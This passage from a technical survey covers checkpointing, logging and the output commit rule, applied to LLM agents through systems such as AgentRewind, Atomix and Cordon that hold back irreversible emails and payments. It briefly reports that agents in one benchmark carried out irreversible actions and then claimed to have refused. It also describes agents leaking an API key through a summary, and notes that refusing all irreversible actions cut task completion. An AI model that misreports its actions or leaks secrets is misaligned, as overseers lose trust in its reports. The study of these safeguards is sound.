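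Agents must also ignore old messages that arrive after a rollback. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) describes a protocol for agents that belong to different people or organisations. An agent that reconnects gets a new incarnation number, so others can distinguish its new messages from those it sent before a crash. A similar number for the coordinator, which puts changes to shared data in order, increases whenever the coordinator recovers.

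If A received a new incarnation number when it rolled back, the other agents could reject any copies of the wrong price still on their way. The system would still need to track dependencies to find the agents that had already used that price.

When agents have different owners, there may also be no one person with the authority to roll them all back. If an agent changes shared data while MPAC's coordinator is down, the recovered coordinator reports the mismatch instead of merging the data automatically. Whoever has authority under the team's rules must then decide what to do.

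### What happened in real teams

The evidence for rolling back part of a team is still limited. Lyu and colleagues tested pairs of agents, and most of the demonstrations by Qian and colleagues involved two or three. None of these experiments measured how much work selective rollback saves in a larger team, so the savings in the price example are calculated rather than measured.

Failed runs of existing multi-agent systems give some idea of what a rollback would have to deal with. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analysed 95 failures from six such systems, mainly on question-answering and programming tasks. A language model read each run in full and traced the error from its origin to the final failure.

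In most of these runs, the error began early and surfaced late. In the larger of the two datasets, the median starting point was 18% of the way through the run, and the median delay before the error surfaced was 67% of the run's length. In a 40-minute run, this would mean an error that starts at about minute 7 and goes unnoticed for about 27 minutes, leaving other agents plenty of time to rely on it.

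Restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so a restored agent would probably have repeated it. In the other four, the error had reached shared state that a local checkpoint didn't cover.

Agents also rarely used evidence that could have prevented the failure. In 68 runs, evidence contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only 7. Agents responded in some way in 34 runs, usually with a retry or a new plan, but none of these responses fully removed the bad state. Typically, the agent changed its next action but kept the mistaken belief behind it, so the same problem returned.

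These findings suggest that finding the mistake and changing course may be harder than restoring a checkpoint. They come from a model's reading of the runs, which people had not systematically checked. The model placed the start of the error within one step of an independent human label in 59% of the cases that had one. The researchers also didn't restore any checkpoints, so the figure of 35 is a judgement about what would have worked. Of the runs, 92 didn't affect any shared or outside system, so they provide little evidence about recovery after a payment or an email.

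### Keeping a lesson from the failed attempt

If an exact restore would repeat the mistake, the agent needs new information when it restarts. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built *AgentRewind* to provide it. The system saves the agent's context and workspace files before each model decision. When the agent concludes that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a short note about what went wrong. The system then restores the context and files from that checkpoint and adds the note to the context.

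In one test, an agent had to repair a software library and build a catalogue of image files. Six of the images were deliberately damaged, and the agent had to leave them that way. It ran the catalogue tool with the wrong setting, and the tool overwrote all six. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the point just before this step, which restored the images and kept the earlier repairs. It also received a note explaining what the setting had done, and it succeeded on its next attempt. Another version of the agent, which restarted from the beginning after each failure, also received notes but failed to complete the task in 26 restarts.

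Zhuang and colleagues tested AgentRewind on 82 engineering tasks and then removed one part at a time:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Without restoring the files | 43.9% |
| Without restoring the context | 65.9% |
| Without the note | 51.2% |

Rewinding without the note was worse than not rewinding. The agent had less information about what had failed and was more likely to try it again. However, the tests made failures easier than usual to recognise, because the test software described the first unmet requirement each time the agent submitted its work.

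The note breaks strict consistency by design. After a rollback, the agent knows the result of an action that, according to its restored state, hasn't happened. In the classical theory, the agent would be an orphan. The researchers allow this because the information helps the agent avoid the same mistake.

The agent still can't safely keep everything it learned. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) separates lessons about how the environment works from claims about its current state. The lesson "this setting overwrites damaged images" is still useful after a rollback, but the claim "the catalogue is complete" becomes false, and keeping it would make the restored state inconsistent.

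Their system, Rollback-Induced Reflection, keeps four kinds of information outside the checkpoints:

- the goal of the task;
- reusable facts about the environment;
- a history of earlier attempts;
- an explanation of why the latest attempt failed.

The rolled-back agent takes the current state only from the restored checkpoint. If an observation depended on an action that the rollback has undone, the agent should check that observation again before relying on it.

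The system also reviews progress at intervals, in case the agent doesn't realise it is stuck. To choose a checkpoint, it looks for the part of the run that caused the problem. It then aims for the latest checkpoint in that part from which the agent can avoid the same obstacle, to keep as much good work as possible. Yu and colleagues report that the average success rate rose by up to 6.57 percentage points across three benchmarks.

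Both systems recover one agent at a time. A team would also have to decide which agents may use the lesson from a discarded run. In the price example, A could keep a note that the supplier's list excludes tax, but it would have to discard any note that B already has the final price. If A put the tax note in shared memory, other agents could depend on a run that the team had discarded. The system would then have to make a deliberate exception for the note, because otherwise its dependency record would require rolling those agents back.

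## Deciding when an output may be released

Suppose P, the main agent in the earlier timeline, emails a customer at minute 57. The email relies on the message that Q sent at minute 52 and P received at minute 55. If Q fails at minute 65 and the two agents have only their independent checkpoints, both roll back to the start. The customer still has the email, but P has no record of sending it, and its second attempt may produce a different answer.

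The remedy is to hold the email until no later failure can undo the state that produced it. Depending on the recovery method, the email may be released immediately or never.

### The output commit rule

A system may release an output only once it is certain to be able to recover the state that produced it, whichever of the tolerated failures comes next. In practice this means one of two conditions:

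- With checkpoints alone, an output may leave once a recovery line covers the state that sent it. The line must include a checkpoint of the sender from that state or later, and no tolerated failure may push the line back past it.
- With logging, an output may leave once every nondeterministic event in its causal past is on stable storage. The causal past contains every event that happened before the output in Lamport's sense, in any process.

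Whether a process can recover may depend on what other processes have stored. Elnozahy and colleagues call a stretch of a process's run stable if the event that started it is in the log, and recoverable if the system can replay the process up to that stretch despite any future failure. A recoverable stretch is always stable, but a stable one may not be recoverable. For example, process P can store everything that happened to it and still be unable to recover, because its state also depends on a model's reply that process Q received but never stored.

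*Exploring Failure Transparency and the Limits of Generic Recovery* (Lowell, Chandra and Chen, 2000) gives an example of the error the rule prevents. A program flips a coin, prints "heads" and crashes. It returns to its state before the flip, flips again and prints "tails". Either result alone would have been correct, but no correct run prints both. If the program saves the result of the flip before printing it, it has to print "heads" again after the crash.

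Their definition of correct recovery allows that second "heads". They accept repeated outputs because preventing them is very hard and users can probably overlook them. Few people would overlook a repeated payment, though, and the output commit rule does not prevent one.

In *Rollback Recovery Methods*, Gribble (2004) calls the precautions before an output expensive but necessary. The only alternative he lists is compensation, in which the system sends the output early and tries to offset it later if needed.

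### One email under each method

Suppose P calls a model at minute 56 to write the email. The latest checkpoints before then are P's from minute 40 and Q's from minute 50. The email depends on three nondeterministic events that these checkpoints don't cover: the model's reply to Q at minute 51, the arrival of Q's message at minute 55, and the model's reply to P at minute 56.

**Uncoordinated checkpointing.** P saves at minute 60, after the email, but this checkpoint helps only if Q has a matching one, taken after Q sends its message at 52 and before it receives anything that P sends after 60. Q next saves at 70. If another message from P arrives before then, P's checkpoint becomes useless. As long as the exchange keeps this pattern, the same thing happens to each later checkpoint, and the email never becomes safe to send. P could ask Q to save early, but that would be coordinated checkpointing.

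**Coordinated checkpointing.** If P and Q save together every 50 minutes, the next joint checkpoint is at minute 100 and the email waits 43 minutes. The system can instead take a joint checkpoint immediately. The email then waits only until the slowest process has saved, which could still take several minutes if Q has to finish a test first.

With communication-induced checkpointing, P can save its state at once, but the other processes catch up only when a message happens to make them save. P can't predict how long that will take unless the system asks them to save.

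With **pessimistic logging**, all three records are already in stable storage, so P sends the email immediately. In the relaxed version, P first writes any records it has put off writing.

With **optimistic logging**, P writes its own two records and asks Q to write the record of its reply. P sends the email when Q confirms the write. If Q crashes before writing the record, P rolls back to minute 55 and discards the unsent email along with the rest of its work since then.

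With **causal logging**, Q's message carried the record of Q's reply, so P already holds all three records. P writes them to storage and sends the email without contacting any other process. It could do so even if Q had crashed at minute 53.

The draft of the survey by Elnozahy and colleagues rates the methods in the same order:

| Method | What the email waits for | Rating of output commit |
|---|---|---|
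| Uncoordinated checkpointing | A recovery line that may never come | Not possible |
| Coordinated checkpointing | A joint checkpoint | Very slow |
| Communication-induced checkpointing | Matching checkpoints in the other processes | Very slow |
| Pessimistic logging | Nothing further | Fastest |
| Optimistic logging | Writes by P and Q | Slow |
| Causal logging | A write by P | Fast |

### How long the wait is in practice

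In 1994, Elnozahy and Zwaenepoel, in *On the Use and Implementation of Message Logging*, measured the delay on 16 networked workstations:

| Method | Seconds before an output can leave |
|---|---|
| Coordinated checkpointing | 1.21, plus 1.3 per megabyte of joint checkpoint |
| Optimistic logging | 0.02, plus 0.038 per process involved, plus 1.3 per megabyte of log |
| Manetho (causal logging) | 0.05 |

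One of the test programs, which solves a large system of equations, used 31.6 megabytes across all the machines. By the paper's formula, a joint checkpoint of all that memory would delay an output by about 42 seconds, more than 800 times the delay with Manetho. A joint checkpoint has to save the state of every machine, while Manetho makes a single small write, and that difference remains even though the hardware is long obsolete.

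But during normal running, with a checkpoint every two minutes, coordinated checkpointing slowed the same program by 2.0%, compared with 5.6% for Manetho. Elnozahy and Zwaenepoel therefore recommended logging for programs that often interact with the outside world, and coordinated checkpointing for the rest. When they combined Manetho with coordinated checkpoints, the slowdown fell to 3.8% and outputs left as quickly as with Manetho alone.

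They also found that optimistic systems were writing more than they needed to before releasing an output. A system only has to store the order in which messages arrived, not their contents, which removes the delay per megabyte. With all 16 processes involved, the wait would be about 0.6 seconds.

Lowell and colleagues tested seven ways of following the rule on four programs. In a text editor, one method saved a checkpoint before each output if anything nondeterministic had happened since the previous checkpoint. This took 7,552 checkpoints in a single session, but only three when the system also logged the user's keystrokes. Logging helped much less in a physics simulation spread over four computers, because messages and other nondeterministic events were so frequent. Saving after each such event took tens of thousands of checkpoints and more than doubled the running time. But the simulation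 produced very little output, so saving all the processes together just before each output took only 15 checkpoints and added 12% to the running time.

In each program, the best method took advantage of whichever kind of event was rare. An agent's emails and payments are usually rare, and its model calls are also rare by a computer's standards, so either approach should add little overhead.

These low overheads depended on memory that survives crashes. With an ordinary disk, the best method slowed the editor by 12% and a chip-design program by 27%, and no method could keep up with the simulation.

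### Saving inputs before using them

A system also has to store inputs separately from its checkpoints, because it can't count on outsiders to repeat them during recovery. If a customer gives P an instruction at minute 54 and P later returns to a checkpoint from minute 50, the checkpoint won't contain the instruction.

An input is a nondeterministic event, so the output commit rule already requires the system to store it before releasing anything that depends on it. The system has to store the input's full contents as well as its place in the order of events, because the customer's instruction can't be regenerated by replaying a process, as Q's message can.

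The safest time to store an input is before the program uses it. Elnozahy and Zwaenepoel's Manetho lets a process wait a little longer, as long as it stores the input before it next sends a message to another process or the outside world. Until then, nothing outside the process depends on the input, but the input is lost if the process crashes before storing it.

Whether that matters depends on what the customer has been told. A customer who gets no reply at least has a reason to try again. But a reply such as "we have received your order" is an output that depends on the order, so the system must store the order before sending the reply.

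### Working while the output waits

So far P has waited whenever its email waits, but it can carry on with other work as long as something else holds the email and keeps track of what the email depends on.

Nightingale, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2006) applied this idea to saving files in *Rethink the Sync*. Normally, a program that saves a file either waits until the data is on disk, which is slow, or continues at once and risks telling the user that the file is safe just before a power cut destroys it. Their Linux file system, xsyncfs, lets the program continue at once but holds its output to the screen or network until the data is on disk. They call this external synchrony, because an outside observer can't tell it apart from a system that waits.

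It works as follows:

1. When a program changes a file, the operating system marks the program as depending on that unsaved change.
2. If the program passes information to another program on the same computer, the second program gets the same mark.
3. If a marked program produces output, the operating system puts the output in a buffer and starts writing the change to disk immediately.
4. Once the disk has everything the output depends on, the operating system releases it.

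If the operating system can't track where a program's information goes, it pauses the program until the data is safe. If there is no output, nobody is waiting, so xsyncfs writes data in batches every five seconds.

On a test made up almost entirely of file operations, xsyncfs was within 7% of the speed of the fast, unsafe option. The fully safe version of the ordinary file system was more than 100 times slower. On a web server, where every reply is an output, holding replies added at most 33 milliseconds to a request on average.

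Nightingale and colleagues also tested whether data was safe once a computer reported it as saved. They had a computer write data continuously and send a message to a second computer after each write, then cut the first computer's power. With the usual settings, the ordinary file system lost data it had already reported as saved, even when the program had explicitly requested that it be forced to disk, because the data had only reached the drive's temporary memory. A system that follows the output commit rule can therefore still release output that depends on data it later loses, if its storage reports data as saved too early.

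*Remus* (Cully, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2008) copies an entire server's state to a backup machine up to 40 times a second. It runs the server as a virtual machine, a complete computer simulated in software. For each copy, it pauses the server briefly, notes what has changed, and lets the server continue while the changes travel to the backup. It holds outgoing network traffic in a queue until the backup confirms that it has the state that produced that traffic.

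Remus doesn't need a log or a deterministic program. If the main machine fails, the backup continues from the latest complete copy and may do something different from what the main machine did in its last few milliseconds. This is harmless because Remus hadn't yet released any output from those milliseconds. Incoming traffic reaches the server without delay, but Remus holds the server's acknowledgements along with its other output. If a crash erases a message the server had just received, the sender gets no acknowledgement and, under the usual internet protocols, sends the message again.

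Cully and colleagues cut the network connection at each stage of the process, and the backup took over within about a second every time. Compiling a large program took 31% longer with 10 copies a second and 103% longer with 40. A web shop benchmark ran at little more than a quarter of its normal speed, mainly because its replies waited in the queue. When set to 40 copies a second, Remus made only about 23 on this benchmark, or one every 43 milliseconds on average.

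That delay badly hurts results on a benchmark built around fast replies, but it would add little to the running time of an agent that spends ten seconds on a model call. Holding an email would barely slow the agent. Holding a payment is more likely to slow it, because the agent may need the receipt before it can do anything else.

### Recoverable but wrong

The output commit rule guarantees that the system can recover the state that sent an output, but not that the state was right. If Q picked the wrong database at minute 51, pessimistic logging stores that choice and everything that follows from it, so P's email meets the rule and goes out immediately with the wrong figure in it.

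Nightingale and colleagues encountered the same distinction when they built xsyncfs from parts of an earlier system, Speculator. Speculator lets a program continue on a guess about a distant file server's reply, and holds the program's output until the guess has proved correct. xsyncfs uses much the same machinery to provide external synchrony, but releases output once the data is durable. Speculator can use the stricter condition because the server's real reply always arrives eventually. Most of an agent's decisions have no pending reply that will show whether they were correct.

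Lowell and colleagues worked out what this means for recovery from bugs. They distinguish stop failures, in which a process simply halts, from propagation failures, in which a bug puts a process into a bad state and it keeps running for a while before it crashes. A system must meet two conditions to survive both kinds.

The first, **Save-work**, requires each process to save all its nondeterministic events that causally precede an output or another save. The requirement for outputs is the output commit rule. The requirement for saves prevents orphans, which are processes that have permanently saved their dependence on another process's lost event and so can neither undo the dependence nor safely produce output again.

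The second, **Lose-work**, says that a process must not save its state when it is already bound to crash. If it does, it will restart from that state and crash again. To find the places where saving is unsafe, Lowell and colleagues separate two kinds of nondeterministic event. Transient events, such as the timing of a signal, may well turn out differently on a second attempt. Fixed events, such as what a user typed or whether the disk is full, probably won't. Their algorithm then works backwards from the crash:

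1. Mark every crash.
2. Mark an event if everything that could come next is marked.
3. Mark an event if something marked could come next and is a fixed nondeterministic event.

The marked events form "dangerous paths." Recovery from propagation failures is guaranteed to be possible if and only if the process never saves its state on a dangerous path. The position of the bug doesn't matter, because a dangerous path extends back from the crash to the last transient event that could have led to a different outcome. That event may occur long before the faulty code runs.

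The two conditions can contradict each other. Suppose a model's reply at minute 10 puts a badly formed date in an agent's state. The agent emails a customer at minute 12, and at minute 15 its calendar software reads the date and crashes. Nothing else unpredictable happens between the reply and the crash. Save-work requires the agent to save the reply before it sends the email at minute 12, but Lose-work forbids any save between minutes 10 and 15, so no recovery method can satisfy both.

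To see how often this happens, Lowell and colleagues inserted seven types of bug into a text editor, nvi, and a database, postgres, and collected about 50 crashes for each type. In 37% of the editor's crashes and 33% of the database's, following Save-work made the program save its state after the bug took effect and before the crash. Only those runs failed to recover.

Those figures apply to bugs that might not recur, but most bugs do. Earlier studies of three large programs had found that only 5–15% of reported bugs depended on transient events. For the rest, the dangerous path goes back to the start of the program, and the starting state is always saved. Lowell and colleagues combined these numbers and estimated that at best about 65% of 15% of crashes, or roughly 10%, leave both conditions intact, so general-purpose recovery can't work in the other 90%.

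The estimate applies bug statistics from three programs to two others, which the researchers admit is questionable. It also leaves out saves made after the last transient event but before the bug takes effect, and counting them would make the result worse. Bugs in the operating system were much less harmful, because many of them stopped the machine before they damaged the program. After operating system crashes, the editor failed to recover in 15% of cases and the database in 3%.

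### What this means for agents

Lowell and colleagues assume that a faulty program crashes before it produces wrong output, but in their own experiment 7–9% of runs produced wrong output and never crashed. Agents probably usually fail this way. For example, an agent may misread an invoice and carry on. The algorithm then often has no crash to work back from, and the first sign of trouble may be the output itself.

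No one seems to have measured how often Save-work and Lose-work conflict in agents, so what follows is an argument from the theory.

Restarting from just before a bad decision should work better for agents than for ordinary programs, because a model samples its replies and could decide differently the second time. This helps only if the error was transient, meaning that it came from an unlucky sample. If the model misread an invoice because the invoice is confusing, it will probably misread it again. Agents that rewound without a note about their mistake did worse than agents that didn't rewind at all, which suggests that such repeated mistakes are common.

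Fast output commit also looks less attractive. If somebody notices Q's mistake at minute 70, the customer has had the wrong figure for 13 minutes under pessimistic logging. With joint checkpoints every 50 minutes, the email would still be in the queue and P could delete it. The slowest workable method gives the best result here, but only by accident, because nobody would use those 43 minutes to check the email, and it would be sent at minute 100 whether it was right or wrong.

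An agent's outputs therefore need to meet a second condition before release. The system must be able to recover the state that produced the email, and someone or something must also have checked what the email says. Stable storage can meet the first condition in milliseconds, but it doesn't help with the second.

Lowell and colleagues suggest several ways for a program to reduce the conflict, and some of them carry over:

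- **Check just before saving.** They advise programs to inspect their own data for damage, especially right before a save, and to stop if they find any. P could look up the figure again in a second source before the email leaves. This catches only the errors that somebody thought to check for.
- **Save less.** A program can save only what it can't work out again, and recompute the rest from an earlier state that may be free of the bug. An agent could keep the customer's instructions and its record of sent emails but rebuild its summaries and plans.

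Pessimistic logging needs only a process's latest checkpoint to recover from a crash, but agents should also keep older ones, because undoing a wrong decision may require them. If someone discovers at minute 70 that Q went wrong at minute 51, they need Q's checkpoint from minute 50, even if Q has saved several times since. The restarted agents will also need to know that the email was sent, because returning to minute 50 won't unsend it.

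### Who counts as outside

The rule applies to messages that leave the system, so applying it requires deciding where the system ends. A receiver is outside the system if the recovery procedure couldn't roll it back when the sender returns to a point before it sent the message. A message to such a receiver is an output, whether the receiver is a person, a printer or a program.

Designs differ in which programs they count as inside the system. Nightingale and colleagues treat a second program on the same computer as inside, because the operating system can trace what it depends on, but treat a program on another computer as outside. Remus, the system built by Cully and colleagues, protects each server separately, so two protected servers hold even the messages they send each other, although Remus could restore either one. Cully and colleagues propose to checkpoint such servers together, which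 would let messages between them flow without delay. The servers would then also have to roll back together, so moving the boundary outwards reduces the number of outputs to hold but increases the work that a rollback can lose.

More of an agent's actions count as outputs than it often seems. Nightingale and colleagues count a write to disk as an output because the data survives a crash. By the same reasoning, if a framework restores an agent's conversation but not its files, every change to a file is an output. So is every note in long-term memory that the checkpoint doesn't cover. A developer can either extend the checkpoint to cover these files and notes or hold the writes until they are safe to release. Text that appears on a user's screen as the agent works is also an output, since the user may act on "your flight is booked" before the booking is logged.

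Another organisation's agent counts as outside even if it keeps good checkpoints of its own. P's recovery procedure isn't authorised to roll that agent back and usually has no record of what it did with P's message. If P accepts a supplier's price, the supplier's agent may order materials within seconds, and P's acceptance is then as final as a letter sent to a person. The two organisations could agree to recover together, but each would have to let the other's failures undo its own work.

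## Holding an agent's emails, payments and posts

Most agent software treats an action as final as soon as the tool returns. If an agent books a flight, emails the customer an itinerary and then finds that the hotel is full, the customer already has the wrong itinerary. To hold the email until it is safe to send, the software has to separate the agent's request from its permanent effect.

For an effect that a system can record but can't restore, *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) gives the same choice as Gribble: withhold it, or compensate for it later. Withholding takes four steps:

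1. Sort each tool's effects by how well the system can undo them.
2. Run the reversible actions at once, and hold the irreversible ones at a gate, a point in the software where an action waits for permission to leave.
3. When the agent has finished, check the task as a whole.
4. Release the held actions, or discard them and undo the rest.

The gate that holds an agent's emails, payments and posts should be in the software around the model, because a model doesn't reliably hold back when it should. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents recognise when not to act, found that some agents carried out an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused.

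### Sorting a tool's effects

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, sort effects by whether the system can undo them and whether it can delay them:

| Effect | Example | If the task succeeds | If the task fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bufferable | Writing a local file | Write the file at the end | Discard the unwritten change |
| Reversible | Changing a database record | Keep the change already made | Restore the old record |
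| Reversible at a cost | Booking a refundable hotel room | Keep the booking already made | Cancel it and pay the fee |
| Irreversible | Sending an email | Send the email at the end | Discard the unsent email |

Researchers disagree about how to classify some actions. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, class a sent email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction. Mohammadi and colleagues class it as irreversible. The label matters because software that runs compensable actions immediately will send the email before anyone has checked it. A correction may be enough if the email gave the wrong meeting time, but not if it contained another customer's medical records.

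"Reversible" also needs a strict definition. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. The system must have a full record of the earlier state, the agent must have the authority to write that state back, and nobody outside may have seen or acted on the change. A public post fails the third condition as soon as someone reads it, even if the agent can delete it.

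Restoring the earlier state can also erase later work. In one test, an agent edited a file and another writer then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed both changes. A merge that removed only the agent's edit kept the later work, but when both edits were on the same line, the software had to leave the file as it was.

A tool can't be classified by its name alone. The right class for "close tab", for example, depends on the page and the browser. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs containing unsaved text and then reopened them. Text in a simple box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a richer editor was lost in all three.

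Waghmare and Sufi drafted classes for 536 real tools, with AI assistance. The draft classed about 62% of the tools as having no effect on the outside world and 21.5% as irreversible. When Sufi reviewed a sample, again with AI assistance, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 of the 73 mismatches were more severe than the draft. Hints from the tools' developers, such as "read-only" or "destructive", gave a different class from the draft for 118 of 481 tools. None of these sets of labels is reliable enough to judge the others by, but the disagreement shows how much judgement the sorting takes. Waghmare and Sufi use the safe default, which is to treat every unclassified tool as irreversible.

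Once the tools have classes, one policy is to refuse any action that the agent couldn't undo. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six models on simulated customer service. Its software looked for a sequence of actions that would reverse each proposed change, scored the sequence by its weakest step and blocked the change if the score was too low. Average task scores rose in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and subject. On retail tasks, the score of one of the stronger models fell from 0.38 to 0.17. These scores measure finished work, not prevented harm, but they show that refusal can keep an agent from finishing its tasks. Many tasks need an irreversible step, so the software has to allow it eventually.

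Zhai and colleagues recommend moving such steps as late as possible. If a user changes the date of a trip before the confirmation email is sent, the agent can rewrite the email. If the email has already been sent, the agent has to send a correction, however well it planned.

### A holiday booking in Atomix

Atomix groups actions into transactions, which are sets of actions that should all become permanent together or not at all. In the example from Mohammadi and colleagues, an agent reserves a hotel, a flight and a rental car, then emails a confirmation to the customer.

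Each tool has an adapter, a short piece of code between the agent and the tool. The adapter reports to Atomix which resources a call will read or change, which class its effect belongs to and, where possible, how to undo it. The tools don't have to change.

**Recording.** The three reservations can be reversed, some at a cost, so they run immediately and the agent receives the providers' real confirmations. The email stops at the gate, and the agent receives a placeholder answer that the email is queued. Atomix records everything the transaction reads and does.

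When every call has returned or been cancelled, the orchestrator seals the transaction. Atomix then accepts no more actions and aborts the transaction if one arrives. Without a seal, Atomix could approve a task while part of it was still running.

**Checking the frontiers.** Other agents may be working on the same reservations. Atomix therefore numbers actions in order, and each number is called an epoch. For a transaction *T*, *e*(*T*) is the highest epoch among its recorded actions. Each resource *r* has its own frontier, a number that only goes up. The orchestrator may raise frontier(*r*) to *e* only after every transaction that uses *r* and has an epoch below *e* has finished, either by committing or by aborting. The commit rule is:

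frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every resource *r* that *T* read or changed

In words, a transaction can become permanent only when no earlier work on the same resources is still to come.

Suppose agent B reads a hotel reservation at epoch 5. Agent A changes the reservation's dates at epoch 8, and B queues an email with the old dates at epoch 12. So *e*(A) is 8 and *e*(B) is 12. The hotel's frontier is 8, so A can commit but B must wait. Once A has committed, the orchestrator raises the frontier to 12.

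B now satisfies the commit rule, but its email is out of date. Atomix keeps a version number for each resource, so it can detect that the reservation has changed since B read it. It aborts B, discards the email and lets B retry with the new dates. Because the frontiers are separate, an agent working on a different hotel doesn't have to wait for either agent.

Before it commits, Atomix can run a check written by the developer, called a pre-commit hook. If the check passes, Atomix accepts the reservations as final and sends the email. If the flight booking had failed, Atomix would have discarded the email and cancelled the other reservations in reverse order. If a cancellation fails, Atomix reports it to the operator as unresolved.

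The hotel and the car company see their reservations before the transaction commits. Another customer might lose the last room to a booking that Atomix cancels a minute later. Mohammadi and colleagues accept this drawback so that Atomix can use ordinary booking services without modifying them.

A test of the frontiers had four agents work on the same orders, some cancelling an order while others changed its address. When agents locked an order only for the length of each call, about five conflicting changes got through per run. Atomix let none through in 100 runs. Locking the order for the whole workflow was just as safe, but agents had to wait for one another even when they were working on different orders.

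### Five hundred emails that should not leave

Mohammadi and colleagues then tested the gate on a workflow that ended with an email. They made the task fail in five ways: a tool error, a timeout, an out-of-date read, a veto by the final check, and the choice of a different plan among several the agent was trying at once. They tested each method of protection 100 times against each failure. No email should have been sent in any of the 500 trials per method.

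| Protection | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Compensation only | 400 |
| Checkpoint replay | 200 |
| None | 500 |
| Atomix with the email in the wrong class | 300 |

In another 500 trials the email should have left, and every method sent all 500.

Compensation failed in every case except the veto, because it acts only after the email is sent. Checkpoint replay failed after tool errors and timeouts, because its retries sent the email again. As the last row shows, the gate depends on how the adapter labels each email and never holds one labeled as reversible.

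Two older techniques also let no invalid emails through. One used tools with separate "try", "confirm" and "cancel" operations, and the other combined locks, a log and rollback. Atomix's perfect score is therefore good evidence for gates in general, but not for Atomix in particular. Its advantage is that developers write less code, about 17 lines per tool compared with about 50 and 30 for the older techniques.

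The gate helps less with ordinary task success. On τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, Mohammadi and colleagues made each tool call fail with a probability of 30%. Atomix and checkpoint replay did about equally well, cleanly completing 17 and 16 of the 30 retail tasks (57% and 53%), while the six other methods managed 0–7%. A different test combined faults, competing agents and a final confirmation that couldn't be undone. At the same fault rate, 65% of runs with Atomix were free of errors such as duplicate or invalid confirmations, compared with 25% for replay.

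The τ-bench agent used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, and the other experiments used models from 2024 and 2025. Current models might finish more tasks and recover from more errors by themselves. The results for the gate should change less with newer models, because the gate holds an email whatever the model does.

The gate itself adds almost no delay. Atomix needed about 8 microseconds per step, while a typical tool call takes between 50 milliseconds and 10 seconds. The delay comes from whatever has to happen before the gate can release an action.

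### Checking a task as a whole

Atomix checks that a task has finished and that its information is current. The pre-commit hook has to check whether the task's actions are acceptable. Most existing safeguards check calls one at a time, so they can miss problems that arise only from a sequence of calls.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that investigates an outage. The agent reads logs that contain an API key, a secret code for accessing a service. It then summarises the logs, writes a repair note and prepares a Slack message to the on-call team. Each step is normal for the job, but if the summary includes the key, the message leaks it. A filter that looks for the exact key may miss a reworded or encoded version.

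Cordon, the system they built, holds the whole task until it can examine the steps together:

- File changes go into shadow state, a private version of the workspace. The agent sees its own changes, but the real files stay as they were.
- Messages and other external actions go into an outbox, a queue of actions waiting to leave. Each entry records the destination, the contents and the earlier results that the contents came from.
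- At the end, Cordon checks the file changes and the outbox against the user's request, the agent's permissions and the organisation's policy.
- If the task passes, Cordon applies the file changes and releases the messages. If it fails, Cordon discards both.

In the outage example, Cordon can follow the records from the Slack message to the summary and on to the log containing the key. It can then block the message without having to recognise the key in the text.

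Chen and colleagues tested this on 45 workflows in which an agent would do something harmful, such as sending out a secret or deleting a large number of files. With no protection, all 45 actions took effect. Cordon stopped all of them, while existing kinds of defence stopped 14, missed 26 and detected 5 only after they took effect.

The gap probably overstates Cordon's advantage. The figure of 14 combines the results of nine kinds of defence, including prompt filters, sandboxes and monitors that only read logs, each tested on five workflows. It isn't the score of any one defence, or of several working together. The researchers also built the workflows themselves, around risks that a task-level check is well suited to catch. Still, the result shows that such a check can catch combinations that narrower ones miss.

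Cordon did not measurably reduce agents' success on ordinary tasks. Agents completed 90.0% of a sample from τ-bench with it and 87.5% without it, and they completed every task in a sample of command-line work either way. Shadow state also makes failed work easy to discard. In 15 trials, Cordon removed a bad step in about 4 milliseconds, and the agent could continue every time. The usual Git commands for restoring files typically left 73 differences behind, because they ignored files that Git wasn't tracking.

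A task-level check can still miss unapproved changes if it examines only what the agent asked for. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Approved Actions* that an approved database update may also trigger a notification that nobody approved. Their system, EffectMatch, collects the lasting changes an action makes and compares them with the approved ones before committing. In tests on 206 business tasks, it allowed every clean run and stopped every incorrect commit. It works only for changes inside an environment it controls.

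*MemTX* (2026) describes a gate that allows an irreversible action only after the agent has committed the beliefs behind it. To issue a refund, for example, an agent must first commit its belief that the customer is eligible, which includes checking that belief for conflicts with what other agents have recorded. Until then, the gate blocks the refund and returns the reason. Reversible tools run without this check, so most of the agent's work isn't delayed.

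### When the agent needs a real reply

A placeholder answer works for a confirmation email because nothing else in the task depends on it. It doesn't work when the agent emails a supplier to ask for a price, because the supplier can't reply to an email that is still in the outbox, and the agent can't continue without the reply.

Such a task has to commit each time it needs an answer from outside. Suppose an agent asks three suppliers for prices, then orders from one of them. It sends the requests in one transaction and the order in a second. If the second transaction fails, the system can discard the order, but the suppliers still have the requests.

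The more often an agent interacts with the outside world, the less the gate can hold back. In a live conversation with a customer, each reply has to leave before the next question can arrive, so the final check can stop only what the agent has done since its last message. Mohammadi and colleagues advise developers to make each transaction the smallest group of actions that must succeed or fail together, and usually not a whole long workflow.

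The placeholder can also mislead the agent into telling the user that it has sent an email that is still queued. Cordon treats the agent's final answer to the user as an external action too, so the answer can wait in the outbox with the email. Software that shows the answer at once should make sure the answer describes the email as "waiting to be sent".

### When several actions have to leave together

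Suppose an agent has to pay a deposit for a venue and email the guests. Both actions pass the check, and the gate releases the payment first. The payment goes through, but the mail server rejects every attempt to send the email. The system can't take back the payment, so the task is left half done.

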